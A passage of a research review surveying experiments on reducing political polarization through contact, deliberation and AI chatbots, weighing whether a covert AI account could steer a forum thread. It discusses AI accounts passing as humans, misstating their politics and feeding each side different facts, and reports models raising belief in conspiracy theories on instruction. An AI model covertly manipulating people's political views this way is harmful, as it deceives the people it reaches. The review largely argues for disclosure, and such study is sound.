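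Six months after the league ended, Christians from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. Some teams had recruited new Muslim players, so the mixed training was not only a habit of playing with old teammates.

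Mousa detected no change in players' behaviour away from the pitch. Players from mixed teams were not measurably more likely to use a voucher at a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul or to attend a mixed social evening. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering about as much as before. However, they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

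Lowe finds the same pattern across experiments. Effects on attitudes and behaviour toward the whole group were 0.14 to 0.20 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. An operator who saw members of the immigration thread treat each other more kindly would therefore have little reason to assume that they thought better of the other camp. Affective polarization concerns the whole camp, so any measure of it would have to cover attitudes toward the whole camp.

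### Conversations between political opponents

In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired American Democrats and Republicans for video calls of about twelve minutes. In their first experiment, all 478 participants talked with a supporter of the other party about their perfect day. Only some participants, chosen at random, were told which party their partner supported.

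Participants who knew their conversation partner belonged to the other party rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer (0.34 SD) than those who didn't know. Three months later, the difference had disappeared. Even right after the call, there was no reliable improvement on nine measures related to democratic accountability, such as refusing to vote for a candidate of one's own party who violates democratic norms.

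In this experiment, both groups talked with an opponent about the same pleasant topic, and the extra warmth came from knowing that the partner was an opponent. A friendly covert AI account with no visible politics is like the unidentified partner. People may enjoy talking to it, but it gives them no particular reason to think better of the other side. To get the extra 9 degrees, the account would have to present itself as a supporter of the other party, so it would be lying about its politics as well as about being a person.

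In a second experiment, with 338 people, the perfect-day conversation again increased warmth, by 0.41 SD. Santoro and Broockman also asked some pairs to discuss what they liked about their own party, and others to discuss what they disliked about the other party. Neither topic had a statistically significant effect on warmth, and people who discussed their own party's strengths felt less listened to. The groups were small, so a modest benefit is still possible. But this result is more relevant to political forums than the perfect-day result, because conversations there are mostly about disagreement.

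But disagreement doesn't always prevent depolarization. Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, invited Democrats and Republicans to test what they called a new social media app. The app paired each user with someone from the other party, without disclosing this, to discuss immigration or gun control under a pseudonym for up to a week. Several days later, in a survey supposedly about health, people who had completed at least ten exchanges were 0.22 SD less polarized than a comparison group that had written an essay on the same topic. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.41, so the true effect could be very small or fairly large.

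The researchers hid the experiment's aim from participants, which is one of the four kinds of concealment in covert steering. The app also deceived some participants by labelling an opponent as a member of their own party. Other participants saw their partner correctly labelled as an opponent or saw no party label.

| Label on the partner | Overall reduction in polarization (SD) | Affective part (SD) | Issue part (SD) |
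|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| False (user's own party) | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The false label did about as well as the true one. With no label, feelings barely changed, which fits Santoro and Broockman's finding that people need to know which side their partner is on. But the experiment was too small to compare the labels precisely. The main result isn't completely secure either. *A comment on Combs et al. (2023)* (Lacko and Prošek, 2025) reproduced the original calculations, but found with a different statistical method that the data favoured an effect over no effect for only two of the results.

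If the false label does work, it probably works in a different way, by making a party look more divided than it did before. A Republican who hears a supposed fellow Republican argue for gun control may then associate being a Republican less strongly with opposing gun control. But the person making the argument was a Democrat, so the argument was not evidence of what Republicans think.

Researchers have recently disagreed about how long such effects last. In *Talking Across the Aisle*, Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi (2026) had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy-relevant facts over video. Affective polarization fell, and the reduction persisted three months later in a survey that disguised its connection to the experiment. The reductions were larger when people were more emotionally engaged in the conversation, so discussing facts that people care about may have a more lasting effect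 than chatting about a perfect day. Participants learned less from opponents than they could have because they didn't trust what opponents knew, and warmer feelings did little to change this.

In EGAP's *Q&A with Members Series*, Robert Blair, Jessica Gottlieb, Amanda Robinson and Emily West conclude that partisans don't necessarily need to talk directly with the other side to change their minds. They describe workshops for American partisans whose effect on a behavioural measure lasted more than six months, although the effects on attitudes faded somewhat.

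Merely showing people the other side's messages can increase polarization. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to follow a Twitter bot for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative, by 0.12 to 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, and the larger figure is for the most attentive followers. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

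The bot resembled covert steering in that it automatically put political messages into people's feeds, but it wasn't designed to mediate. The messages came from prominent partisans addressing their own supporters and didn't respond to the reader's views, so reading them was unlike contact in Allport's sense. For an AI account, fairly representing each camp's arguments to the other may not be enough to reduce polarization, and could make one camp angrier.

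### Deliberation

Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants exchange reasons and information before judging. It is meant to improve judgement, whereas contact experiments mostly try to change feelings, and any reduction in polarization is a side effect. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring members of the sample together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. Participants answer privately and are not asked to reach a consensus.

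The best-known test is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend in 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Participants received briefing materials that people from both parties had checked for balance. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in small mixed groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts and politicians who disagreed with each other. A control group stayed home and answered the same surveys as the participants.

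Participants' positions changed greatly on some of the most divisive proposals. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Dislike of the other party also decreased substantially, and the control group showed no comparable changes. Issue polarization and affective polarization therefore fell together here, unlike in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

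The control group rules out the explanation that the whole country was calming down that month. It doesn't completely rule out self-selection, because people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be easier to influence than others. In a follow-up about a year later, reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that the deliberators still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. They attribute this to greater political engagement. This is a notable effect for one weekend, but it doesn't measure how much of the warmth toward the other party remained.

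It is also impossible to tell which part of the weekend produced the effect, because every participant got all of it. The balanced briefings give people a common set of facts, so they argue less about what is true and more about what to do. Moderators keep confident speakers from dominating and stop insults before they spread. In mixed groups, people meet their opponents and learn that they have reasons for their views, have families, and are often less extreme than expected. Several days together also allow for meals and small talk, which may matter as much as any scheduled activity.

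In Santoro and Broockman's experiment, strangers who talked about party differences on a call for a quarter of an hour, with no briefing or moderator, did not become detectably warmer. Participants in America in One Room, who had both briefings and moderators, did become warmer after discussing equally divisive subjects. This suggests that structure helps people disagree without resenting each other, but the evidence is tentative because the two settings differ in many other ways, especially length. The conversations studied by Combs and colleagues also had no moderator, but people whose partners wrote more civilly tended to depolarize more, and part of a moderator's job is to keep discussion civil.

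### A yardstick for effect sizes

An effect of 5 or 10 points on a feeling thermometer is hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect other treatments produce. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024) provide a comparison in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They collected proposals from academics and practitioners, selected 25 that could run in a short online survey, and tested them on 32,059 Americans. They used the same outcome measures for every treatment, so the results are much easier to compare than results from separate studies.

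Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced partisan animosity, and the most successful reduced it by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The strongest treatments showed sympathetic people with different political beliefs or emphasized an identity that both parties share. One of the best was a beer advertisement in which strangers with opposing views build a bar together before they find out what they disagree about. Far fewer treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and one of the most effective of these corrected people's mistaken beliefs about the other side's views.

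By this standard, Santoro and Broockman's 9 degrees is a strong result, and the 5.3 points that Kim and colleagues got from an agreeing chatbot of the opposing party is respectable but unremarkable. The comparison is rough, since one figure measures warmth toward the other party's voters and the other measures a gap between two ratings. A few minutes of video can do about as well as a live conversation, at least in the short run. Anyone who proposes to deceive a forum for a gain of five points should therefore explain why an openly posted video wouldn't be enough.

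### What a hidden AI could supply

A language model can supply some of the ingredients of contact and deliberation. It can summarize both sides' arguments, ask people what they mean, respond politely to insults and point out a goal that two opponents share. AI mediators do these things openly, without pretending to be anyone.

Other ingredients are difficult to combine with secrecy. Allport's fourth condition is support from an authority or custom, which presumably helps because participants can see it. A forum's moderators could secretly approve a hidden account, but members would not know that anyone they respect supported the contact. Equal status is also a problem because the account looks like just another member, while its operator knows the purpose of the conversation and everyone else doesn't. The AI also has to invent an answer when participants describe their perfect day.

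The most serious difficulty is that fabricated contact may teach people false things about their opponents. Pettigrew and Tropp proposed that contact works partly by teaching people about the other group, but in fabricated contact the member of that group is invented. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an opposing-party chatbot that agreed with participants reduced the distance they perceived between themselves and that party on the issue by 11.3 points on a 100-point scale, even though they knew it was an AI.

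The chatbot agreed and stayed civil because it was instructed to. A Democrat who opposed the government's tariffs would have met a Republican who also opposed them, however many actual Republicans did. Partisans often exaggerate how far apart the parties are, so a fabricated moderate may still move their beliefs closer to the truth. But nothing in the method prevents them from then underestimating the gap.

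Suppose that 30% of the people who want fewer immigrants would accept the proposal for faster asylum decisions, but a member of the other camp thinks only 10% would. Suppose also that this belief carries as much weight as ten past encounters, one of them with someone who would accept. Ten new encounters with typical opponents, three of whom accept, raise the estimate to 4 out of 20, or 20%, which is still too low but closer to the true figure. Ten encounters with hidden accounts that all accept raise it instead to 11 out of 20, or 55%, nearly twice the true figure. After three such accounts, the estimate would be 4 out of 13, or 31%, which is almost exactly right only because the operator happened to stop at three.

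A thermometer would record the person who believes 55% as a success, quite possibly a greater one than the person who believes 20%. To detect the problem, a study would have to compare what participants believe about the other side with what the other side actually thinks. Such errors could also cause harm later. Someone who expects most opponents to compromise, and then meets several who refuse, might conclude that they are acting in bad faith. The chatbot's effect faded within a month, which limits the damage from one conversation, but a hidden account active every day would keep renewing the effect.

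Littman, Scacco and Weiss (2023), whose chapter is listed on WZB's *Intergroup Contact* page, count exposure to fictional people as a form of contact. A sympathetic opponent in a film does not deceive viewers, because they know that a writer created the character and can decide how much to conclude from it. Readers of a forum thread lack that knowledge when they take a covert AI account for a real person who chose to say what it posts.

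An operator could try to give participants an accurate picture of their opponents by matching the fake accounts to opinion surveys, so that three in ten accept the proposal and seven refuse. But most of the fake opponents would then say no, which is unlikely to calm the thread. It would be simpler to post the survey results, with their source, from a labelled account. An AI could also look for two real members of opposite camps who agree more than they realize and suggest that they talk. Whatever they learned about each other would then come from a real opponent.

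## Experiments in which one person talks with a chatbot

A chatbot can talk with thousands of people separately under the same written instructions, so researchers can randomly assign people to different instructions and compare the results. In the experiments on depolarization, people knew that they were talking to an AI but often did not know what it was trying to achieve. These experiments can therefore test what happens when the AI's aim is hidden. They provide little evidence about hiding that it is an AI, who operates it, or that several accounts are coordinated.

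### A chatbot told to find the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closest to testing what the operator in the immigration thread wants to do. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans rated how much the next administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). Walter excluded people who chose the midpoint, 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. Participants then had six minutes to chat about the issue with GPT-4o. Walter randomly assigned them to either a depolarizing chatbot or a comparison chatbot.

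Walter instructed the depolarizing chatbot to act as a "skilled, neutral persuader" and get everyone to choose 4. It received the participant's initial answer and two lists of fact-checked arguments, one for people who wanted less support and one for people who wanted more. Participants couldn't see these instructions, but Walter also told the chatbot to make clear that it favored the moderate position. Participants could therefore tell which way it was arguing, but not that it was using different arguments to steer people on the other side to the same answer.

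Of the people who talked with the depolarizing chatbot, 32.8% moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9.1% of the comparison group. Most people in both groups didn't move. Average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points (0.42 SD) more with the depolarizing chatbot than in the comparison group. Walter describes this as a reduction of about 20 percentage points, which presumably means about a fifth of the starting distance.

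Liberals and conservatives moved toward each other, so this was mediation rather than a shift to one side. The average liberal's score fell from 4.70 to 4.53 and the average conservative's rose from 2.84 to 2.95, which narrowed the gap from 1.86 to 1.58. In the comparison group, the gap went from 1.80 to 1.84.

A minority of participants moved much further than the average. If the additional 24% who moved closer account for the whole effect, they moved by about 1.6 points each. After the chat, the midpoint, 4, was about 7.5 times as popular in their group as in the other. The effect was still statistically significant about a month later, when 70% of the participants took what looked like an unrelated survey under another researcher's name. This makes it less likely that people were just giving the answer the chatbot had recommended, since those who had picked 4 to please the researcher would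 have had little reason to pick it again.

Feelings changed much less than positions. The two groups ended up about equally warm toward people with a very different opinion on Ukraine, and about equally likely to think that such people shared their moral values. The depolarizing group reported understanding their opponents better, but it had already scored 2.5 points higher on that question before the chat. Walter compared only the scores afterwards, so part of the difference may have been there from the start. Few people in either group clicked through to contact their representative in Congress, and Walter found no significant difference between the groups.

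### The comparison chatbot

Walter calls the comparison chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and more confident in them. It was to offer facts that supported their view and avoid anything that might prompt doubt. Walter wanted both groups to spend the same time discussing Ukraine with an AI, so that any difference would come from persuasion and not from merely thinking about the subject. That is a sensible goal, but a chatbot that strengthens whatever people already believe could itself polarize them. The comparison would then count this as part of the depolarizing chatbot's success:

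measured effect = movement toward the midpoint with the depolarizing chatbot − movement toward the midpoint with the validating chatbot

If the depolarizing chatbot moved people 0.30 points inward and the validating one pushed them 0.09 points outward, the measured effect would be 0.39. Such an outward push is a realistic concern because Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that AI-generated messages reinforced people's existing beliefs in studies by the sociologist Robb Willer.

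Walter's figures suggest that the distortion was small for people's positions. In the comparison group, slightly more people moved toward the midpoint (9.1%) than away from it (6.7%), and the gap between liberals and conservatives grew by only 0.04. But validation may also have kept some people from wavering, and measuring how many would require a group without such a chatbot.

The problem is worse for the other measures. People who talked with the depolarizing chatbot were less certain of their opinions than the comparison group, but the comparison chatbot was designed to make people more certain. They also trusted their chatbot less and enjoyed the conversation less, which is unsurprising because the comparison chatbot agreed with everything people said.

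Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, used a better comparison. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, a disclosed chatbot built on GPT-4o-mini argued against one of each participant's most polarized views, while the comparison group had a pleasant, non-political chat. Positions became less extreme in the groups that heard counterarguments, so Walter's main result probably doesn't depend on the validating chatbot.

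Hruschka and Appel also varied how the chatbot argued. One version was firm and direct. Another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. People who talked with that version felt warmer toward human opponents and were more willing to talk with them. Walter instructed the chatbot to use a likeable tone but also to make clear that it wasn't asking for people's opinions. That might be why it changed people's positions but not their feelings.

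### A chatbot, a person or a page of text

In the second experiment, Walter asked 838 Americans whether the country should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year. One group talked with a depolarizing GPT-4o chatbot. Another talked with a participant from the opposing side, who would earn a dollar for moving them toward the midpoint. Walter asked these human persuaders not to lie or reveal their goal. The third group read a list of ten arguments, five for reducing immigration and five against, which the chatbot and the human persuaders also had.

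| Change from before to after | AI chat | Human chat | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the midpoint (scale points) | −0.14* | −0.10 | −0.24* |
| Warmth toward people with opposing views (0–100) | +2.5 | −2.7 | +0.7 |
| Belief that they share one's moral values (0–100) | +2.9* | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| Understanding of their view (0–100) | −2.7 | −4.6* | −3.8* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

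Walter puts the reduction in polarization at roughly 10 percentage points for all three. The text had the largest effect on positions, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Walter again excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some participants would probably have drifted toward it just by answering twice. There was no untreated group to measure this drift, so part of each change may not be an effect of the treatment.

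The result for the text weakens the case for steering people covertly, because the text openly presented both sides' arguments on one page for readers to judge. People did enjoy the chatbot more, felt that it addressed their concerns better and became slightly more inclined to credit opponents with shared moral values. But they didn't behave more generously. When participants could share a dollar with someone from the other side, all three groups gave 20 to 25 cents on average. The better understanding of opponents found in the first experiment did not recur either.

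One finding suggests that hiding the AI could help. The recruitment platform's rules required Walter to tell the human-chat group that they would talk with a person. Before any conversation began, this group was about 9 points warmer toward people with opposing views than the other two groups, and more willing to compromise. Walter suggests that expecting to meet a human changed how people felt. If so, an AI that passes for a person might benefit from the same expectation. But people who disliked the idea of meeting an opponent may have dropped out, and the analysis included only those who finished the study. The conversations themselves didn't increase the warmth further and may have reduced it.

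### Chatbots without a depolarizing instruction

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one that has no instructions to reduce polarization. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the effects of such conversations with those of deliberative polls. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room, and the rest talked about travel.

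Talking with a model tended to shift average support for a proposal in the same direction as a deliberative poll had. But the polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, whereas the gap was 0.03 points wider after the conversations, a change indistinguishable from zero. The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points after the conversations, though not significantly more than among people who had talked about travel.

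Hewitt and colleagues did not pre-register the analysis of the partisan gap. The polls and the conversations also involved different people in different years, and a deliberative poll takes far longer than a ten-minute chat. The comparison is therefore much weaker than one based on random assignment.

The instructions could explain why Walter's chatbot reduced the gap and these models didn't. Walter's chatbot had a goal, information about which side the participant was on, and a list of arguments against that side. Hewitt and colleagues told their models only to conceal their name and maker, and the suggested opening message asked the model to be a discussion partner and help the user explore their own views. A model in that role may never raise the other side's best arguments unless the user asks for them. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users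 what they want to hear, may have prevented depolarization, though they didn't test this.

Two other results fit this explanation. Walter's validating chatbot, which was designed to be sycophantic, also left the gap almost unchanged. Hruschka and Appel's chatbots, which were told to argue back, made participants' positions less extreme.

The studies also differ in other ways. Walter chose one divisive issue at a time and excluded people in the middle. Hewitt and colleagues averaged over 65 proposals on subjects as varied as wealth taxes, hydrogen fuel and chatbot design, but left out immigration because the earlier polling on it was out of date. A proper test of the depolarizing instruction would give the same model to similar people with and without it.

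If the instruction does make the difference, polarization won't fall just because more people talk with chatbots. Someone will have to choose a target opinion for the chatbots, and even the midpoint of a scale is open to dispute.

### Chatbots that represent a party

A chatbot can also try to change what people think of their opponents, instead of arguing for a compromise. Kim and colleagues tried this with the disclosed chatbot that lowered the thermometer gap by 5.3 points when it represented the other party and agreed with the participant. Their theory is that people expect allies to agree with them and opponents to disagree. A conversation that breaks this pattern would make party labels seem less informative about what someone thinks, and make the parties seem closer together.

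Kim and colleagues tested all four combinations of party and agreement. A chatbot that represented the other party and disagreed with the participant, as people would expect it to, also lowered the gap by 3.0 points, which doesn't fit the theory. But this effect disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and the researchers suspect that the chatbot's civility caused the effect. A chatbot that represented the participant's own party and disagreed had a significant effect only among Democrats. It also caused the only change that lasted a month, which was that people thought their own party was further from them on the issue.

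The comparison group in this experiment had the same weakness as Walter's. Its members talked with an ally who agreed with them, which might itself increase polarization, so some of the 5.3 points could reflect a rise in this group rather than a fall in the other. Kim and colleagues chose this baseline because most political conversations are between people who agree, so the figure is still useful as a comparison with ordinary political conversation.

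About a quarter of participants failed a check of whether they understood what the chatbot represented, and effects were larger among those who passed. Forum users who skim a comment would probably misread it more often.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five experiments, with 3,960 people, that used more neutral comparisons. In one, Democrats talked for ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot told to answer as a typical Republican. They then rated Republicans 29.2 on the feeling thermometer, compared with 17.0 for people who had chatted about cats and dogs and 17.1 for people who had played *Space Invaders*. In a later experiment, most of the gain in warmth disappeared within a week. Another experiment gave people a choice between three minutes with a real supporter of the other party and three minutes thinking about their own death. After a chat about immigration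 with an opposing-party chatbot, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% after a chat about cats and dogs.

These experiments also tested whether the chatbot gave people an accurate picture of their opponents. On a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, actual Republicans averaged 3.73 and the chatbot representing them scored 3.08, so it made them look less concerned than they were. But Democrats had assumed Republicans were even less concerned, and the conversation moved their estimates closer to the truth. An inaccurate imitation can therefore correct a false belief if the belief is even less accurate. Republicans started with a more accurate view of Democrats, and their estimates improved less.

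People were less keen to avoid an opponent they knew was an AI. On average, they would accept 9.65 minutes of thinking about their own death to avoid three minutes with a human opponent, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid an AI one. Disclosure therefore has a practical advantage, which an AI posing as a human would lose because people would try to avoid it as they avoid human opponents.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

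Wider research on persuasion helps explain which depolarizing chatbots are likely to work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. The models were instructed to persuade people of a particular position, whether moderate or not. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to information about the individual added less than half a point on average.

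Deep canvassing, a gentler technique that relies on non-judgemental listening and personal stories, changed positions less than the simple instruction did. But in Hruschka and Appel's experiments, a listening style increased warmth. An operator may therefore need one method to reduce issue polarization and another to reduce affective polarization.

Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, which seems to contradict Walter's result for the text. But their message was 200 words, while Walter's readers got all ten arguments and the typical AI chat contained five. If people are persuaded mostly by information, a page with more of it could make up for the lack of conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also studied whether tailoring and interaction help. According to PsyPost's *Artificial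 intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), a simple argument worked about as well as a tailored debate.

Walter found that AI chats with more arguments moved people less, and infers that the extra arguments were repetitive and put people off. But the chatbot had been told to stop only once the participant was convinced, so the longer chats were probably with the people who resisted most. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned strategies at random, so their evidence on the value of information is stronger.

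Chatbots were less accurate when they gave more information. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. So an operator who insisted on accuracy might lose little persuasiveness.

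Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether the truth has an advantage. Their 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against one. The difference between those effects could be due to chance. The standard version did about as well in both directions. A chatbot's success in moving people toward a position, whether a conspiracy theory or a compromise, is therefore poor evidence that the position is right.

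Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief in conspiracy theories to 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. A depolarizing system such as EvoCorps, whose reward has no term for truth, could easily adopt this safeguard. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories even without the instruction, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

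Even the chatbot restricted to accurate claims could palter, or mislead people with true statements, by leaving out context or arranging facts to suggest a false conclusion. When Costello and colleagues told people afterwards which claims had been false and had a second chatbot correct them, belief in the conspiracy theories fell below its starting level, but a hidden operator would have no reason to offer such a correction.

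### From a private chat to a public thread

These experiments can show that a few minutes of conversation changed people's answers and which instructions work better for people who are paying attention, but not how many people in a public thread would pay attention.

Walter removed people who failed attention checks. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to start a conversation, and two turns were enough to earn the full payment, but participants stayed for seven on average, so many people seem to find these conversations interesting once they have started. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that people would keep up long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Kim and colleagues treat their immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change. A comment in a thread would probably affect each reader less than a chatbot conversation does, but it can reach many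 more people.

People in a thread also have an audience. Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the chat, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, it reduced the proportion who would post in the theory's favour by 23.9 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, it increased that proportion by less than 9 points with any model, even where private belief had risen by more than 20 points on its scale. People's public posts are thus an unreliable guide to what they have come to believe, and an operator who judged success by the tone of the thread could overestimate or underestimate the effect on belief.

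Private chats also let a chatbot give each side different facts without either side noticing. Walter's chatbot had instructions to tell opponents of aid to Ukraine that "we don't pay all that much", about 0.35% of GDP, and to tell supporters that "we pay a lot", about $175 billion. Both figures came from published sources, but each participant got only the one that pushed them toward the midpoint. In a forum, both sides would see both replies, and someone would soon question the inconsistency.

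## Experiments with AI in group discussions, disclosed and hidden

In a group discussion, everyone can read what the AI writes, and people respond to each other as well as to the AI. The AI can help without arguing for anything, by rewording people's messages, drafting a statement for them to vote on, or suggesting what to discuss next. Researchers have tried all of these roles more or less openly. The AI can also make arguments of its own, and for that role one team has compared a labelled AI with an unlabelled one, the comparison that the case for secrecy depends on.

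### Rewording people's messages

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 experiment that paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, a model several generations older than today's. On every other turn, the assistant held back the person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner was entitled to a different view, and one was simply more polite. The person could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

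The partners benefited most. When the assistant made at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents and hear them out, and about 6 points more willing after a full-length chat with four suggestions. The assistant did not change people's positions on guns more than an ordinary chat did. The researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no lasting effect.

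This role was less open than it looks, because only the person with the assistant saw a tutorial about it, and the partner apparently read AI-worded messages with no label. The missing label may have helped. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) cites earlier research in which people thought less of a message when they believed an AI had helped to write it. But the partner was not misled about the most important fact, that a real opponent had chosen to send those words.

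Huq and colleagues tested a similar assistant in groups. In sessions with AI help, every participant received suggestions. The 711 American participants discussed a divisive topic in groups of three or four over four three-minute rounds, and could switch groups after each round. One version of the assistant, built on GPT-4o, reinforced the user's own stance. Another also considered the other members' stances and looked for common ground.

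The researchers measured how similar opinions were within each group, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean more sorting by opinion. With the common-ground assistant, this measure fell by 0.135 over the session. When the assistant only reinforced people's own views, the measure did not fall significantly relative to sessions without AI. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so opinions had not converged. People had become more willing to stay in groups with differing opinions, which neither a feeling thermometer nor a seven-point opinion scale would measure.

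In a supplementary experiment the following year, the researchers showed people advice to look for common ground in place of the AI's suggestions, and found no detectable effect on sorting. The AI's help with wording therefore seems to have mattered, although this comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment. People sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without editing them.

### The Habermas Machine

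The best-known AI mediator drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like a human mediator who meets each party in private before proposing a text. A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

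1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that combine these opinions.
3. Another model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election, and the candidates that do best go to the group.
5. The members rank these statements themselves and privately write critiques of the winner.
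6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule in step 4 prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Under a simple first-choice vote, a compromise that most members like could lose just because the model wrote three slightly different versions of it. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an old Google DeepMind model, so a current system would probably write better statements.

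Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for writing statements that the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for those statements being longer.

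After critiquing the original statement, groups preferred the revised version about two-thirds of the time. They may have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some groups received revisions from a machine that had not seen their critiques. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided, using the following index:

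group agreement = difference between the percentage who agree with a position and the percentage who disagree

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose after mediated deliberation but not when people simply read each other's opinions, so the machine reduced issue polarization in this sense. However, the index counts only which side people are on, so the score stays the same if someone moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" but jumps from 60 to 100 if the last dissenter gives in. Support for the majority position did increase, so part of the convergence may have come from minorities giving way. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports, though, that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers alone would justify.

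The original team repeated the experiment in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of people in the UK and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on who was sampled, but a replication by a different team would be stronger evidence.

Critics have mostly questioned the goal rather than the results. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. A deliberative poll, by contrast, starts with balanced briefings. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. That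 side is weak here because members write to the machine and never talk to each other, so there is little reason to expect the warmth that contact between opponents can produce.

All participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure made the machine less effective. But the machine clearly worked without secrecy, and secrecy seems unlikely to have added much, because members could compare each statement with their own opinion and vote against it.

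### Choosing what to discuss next

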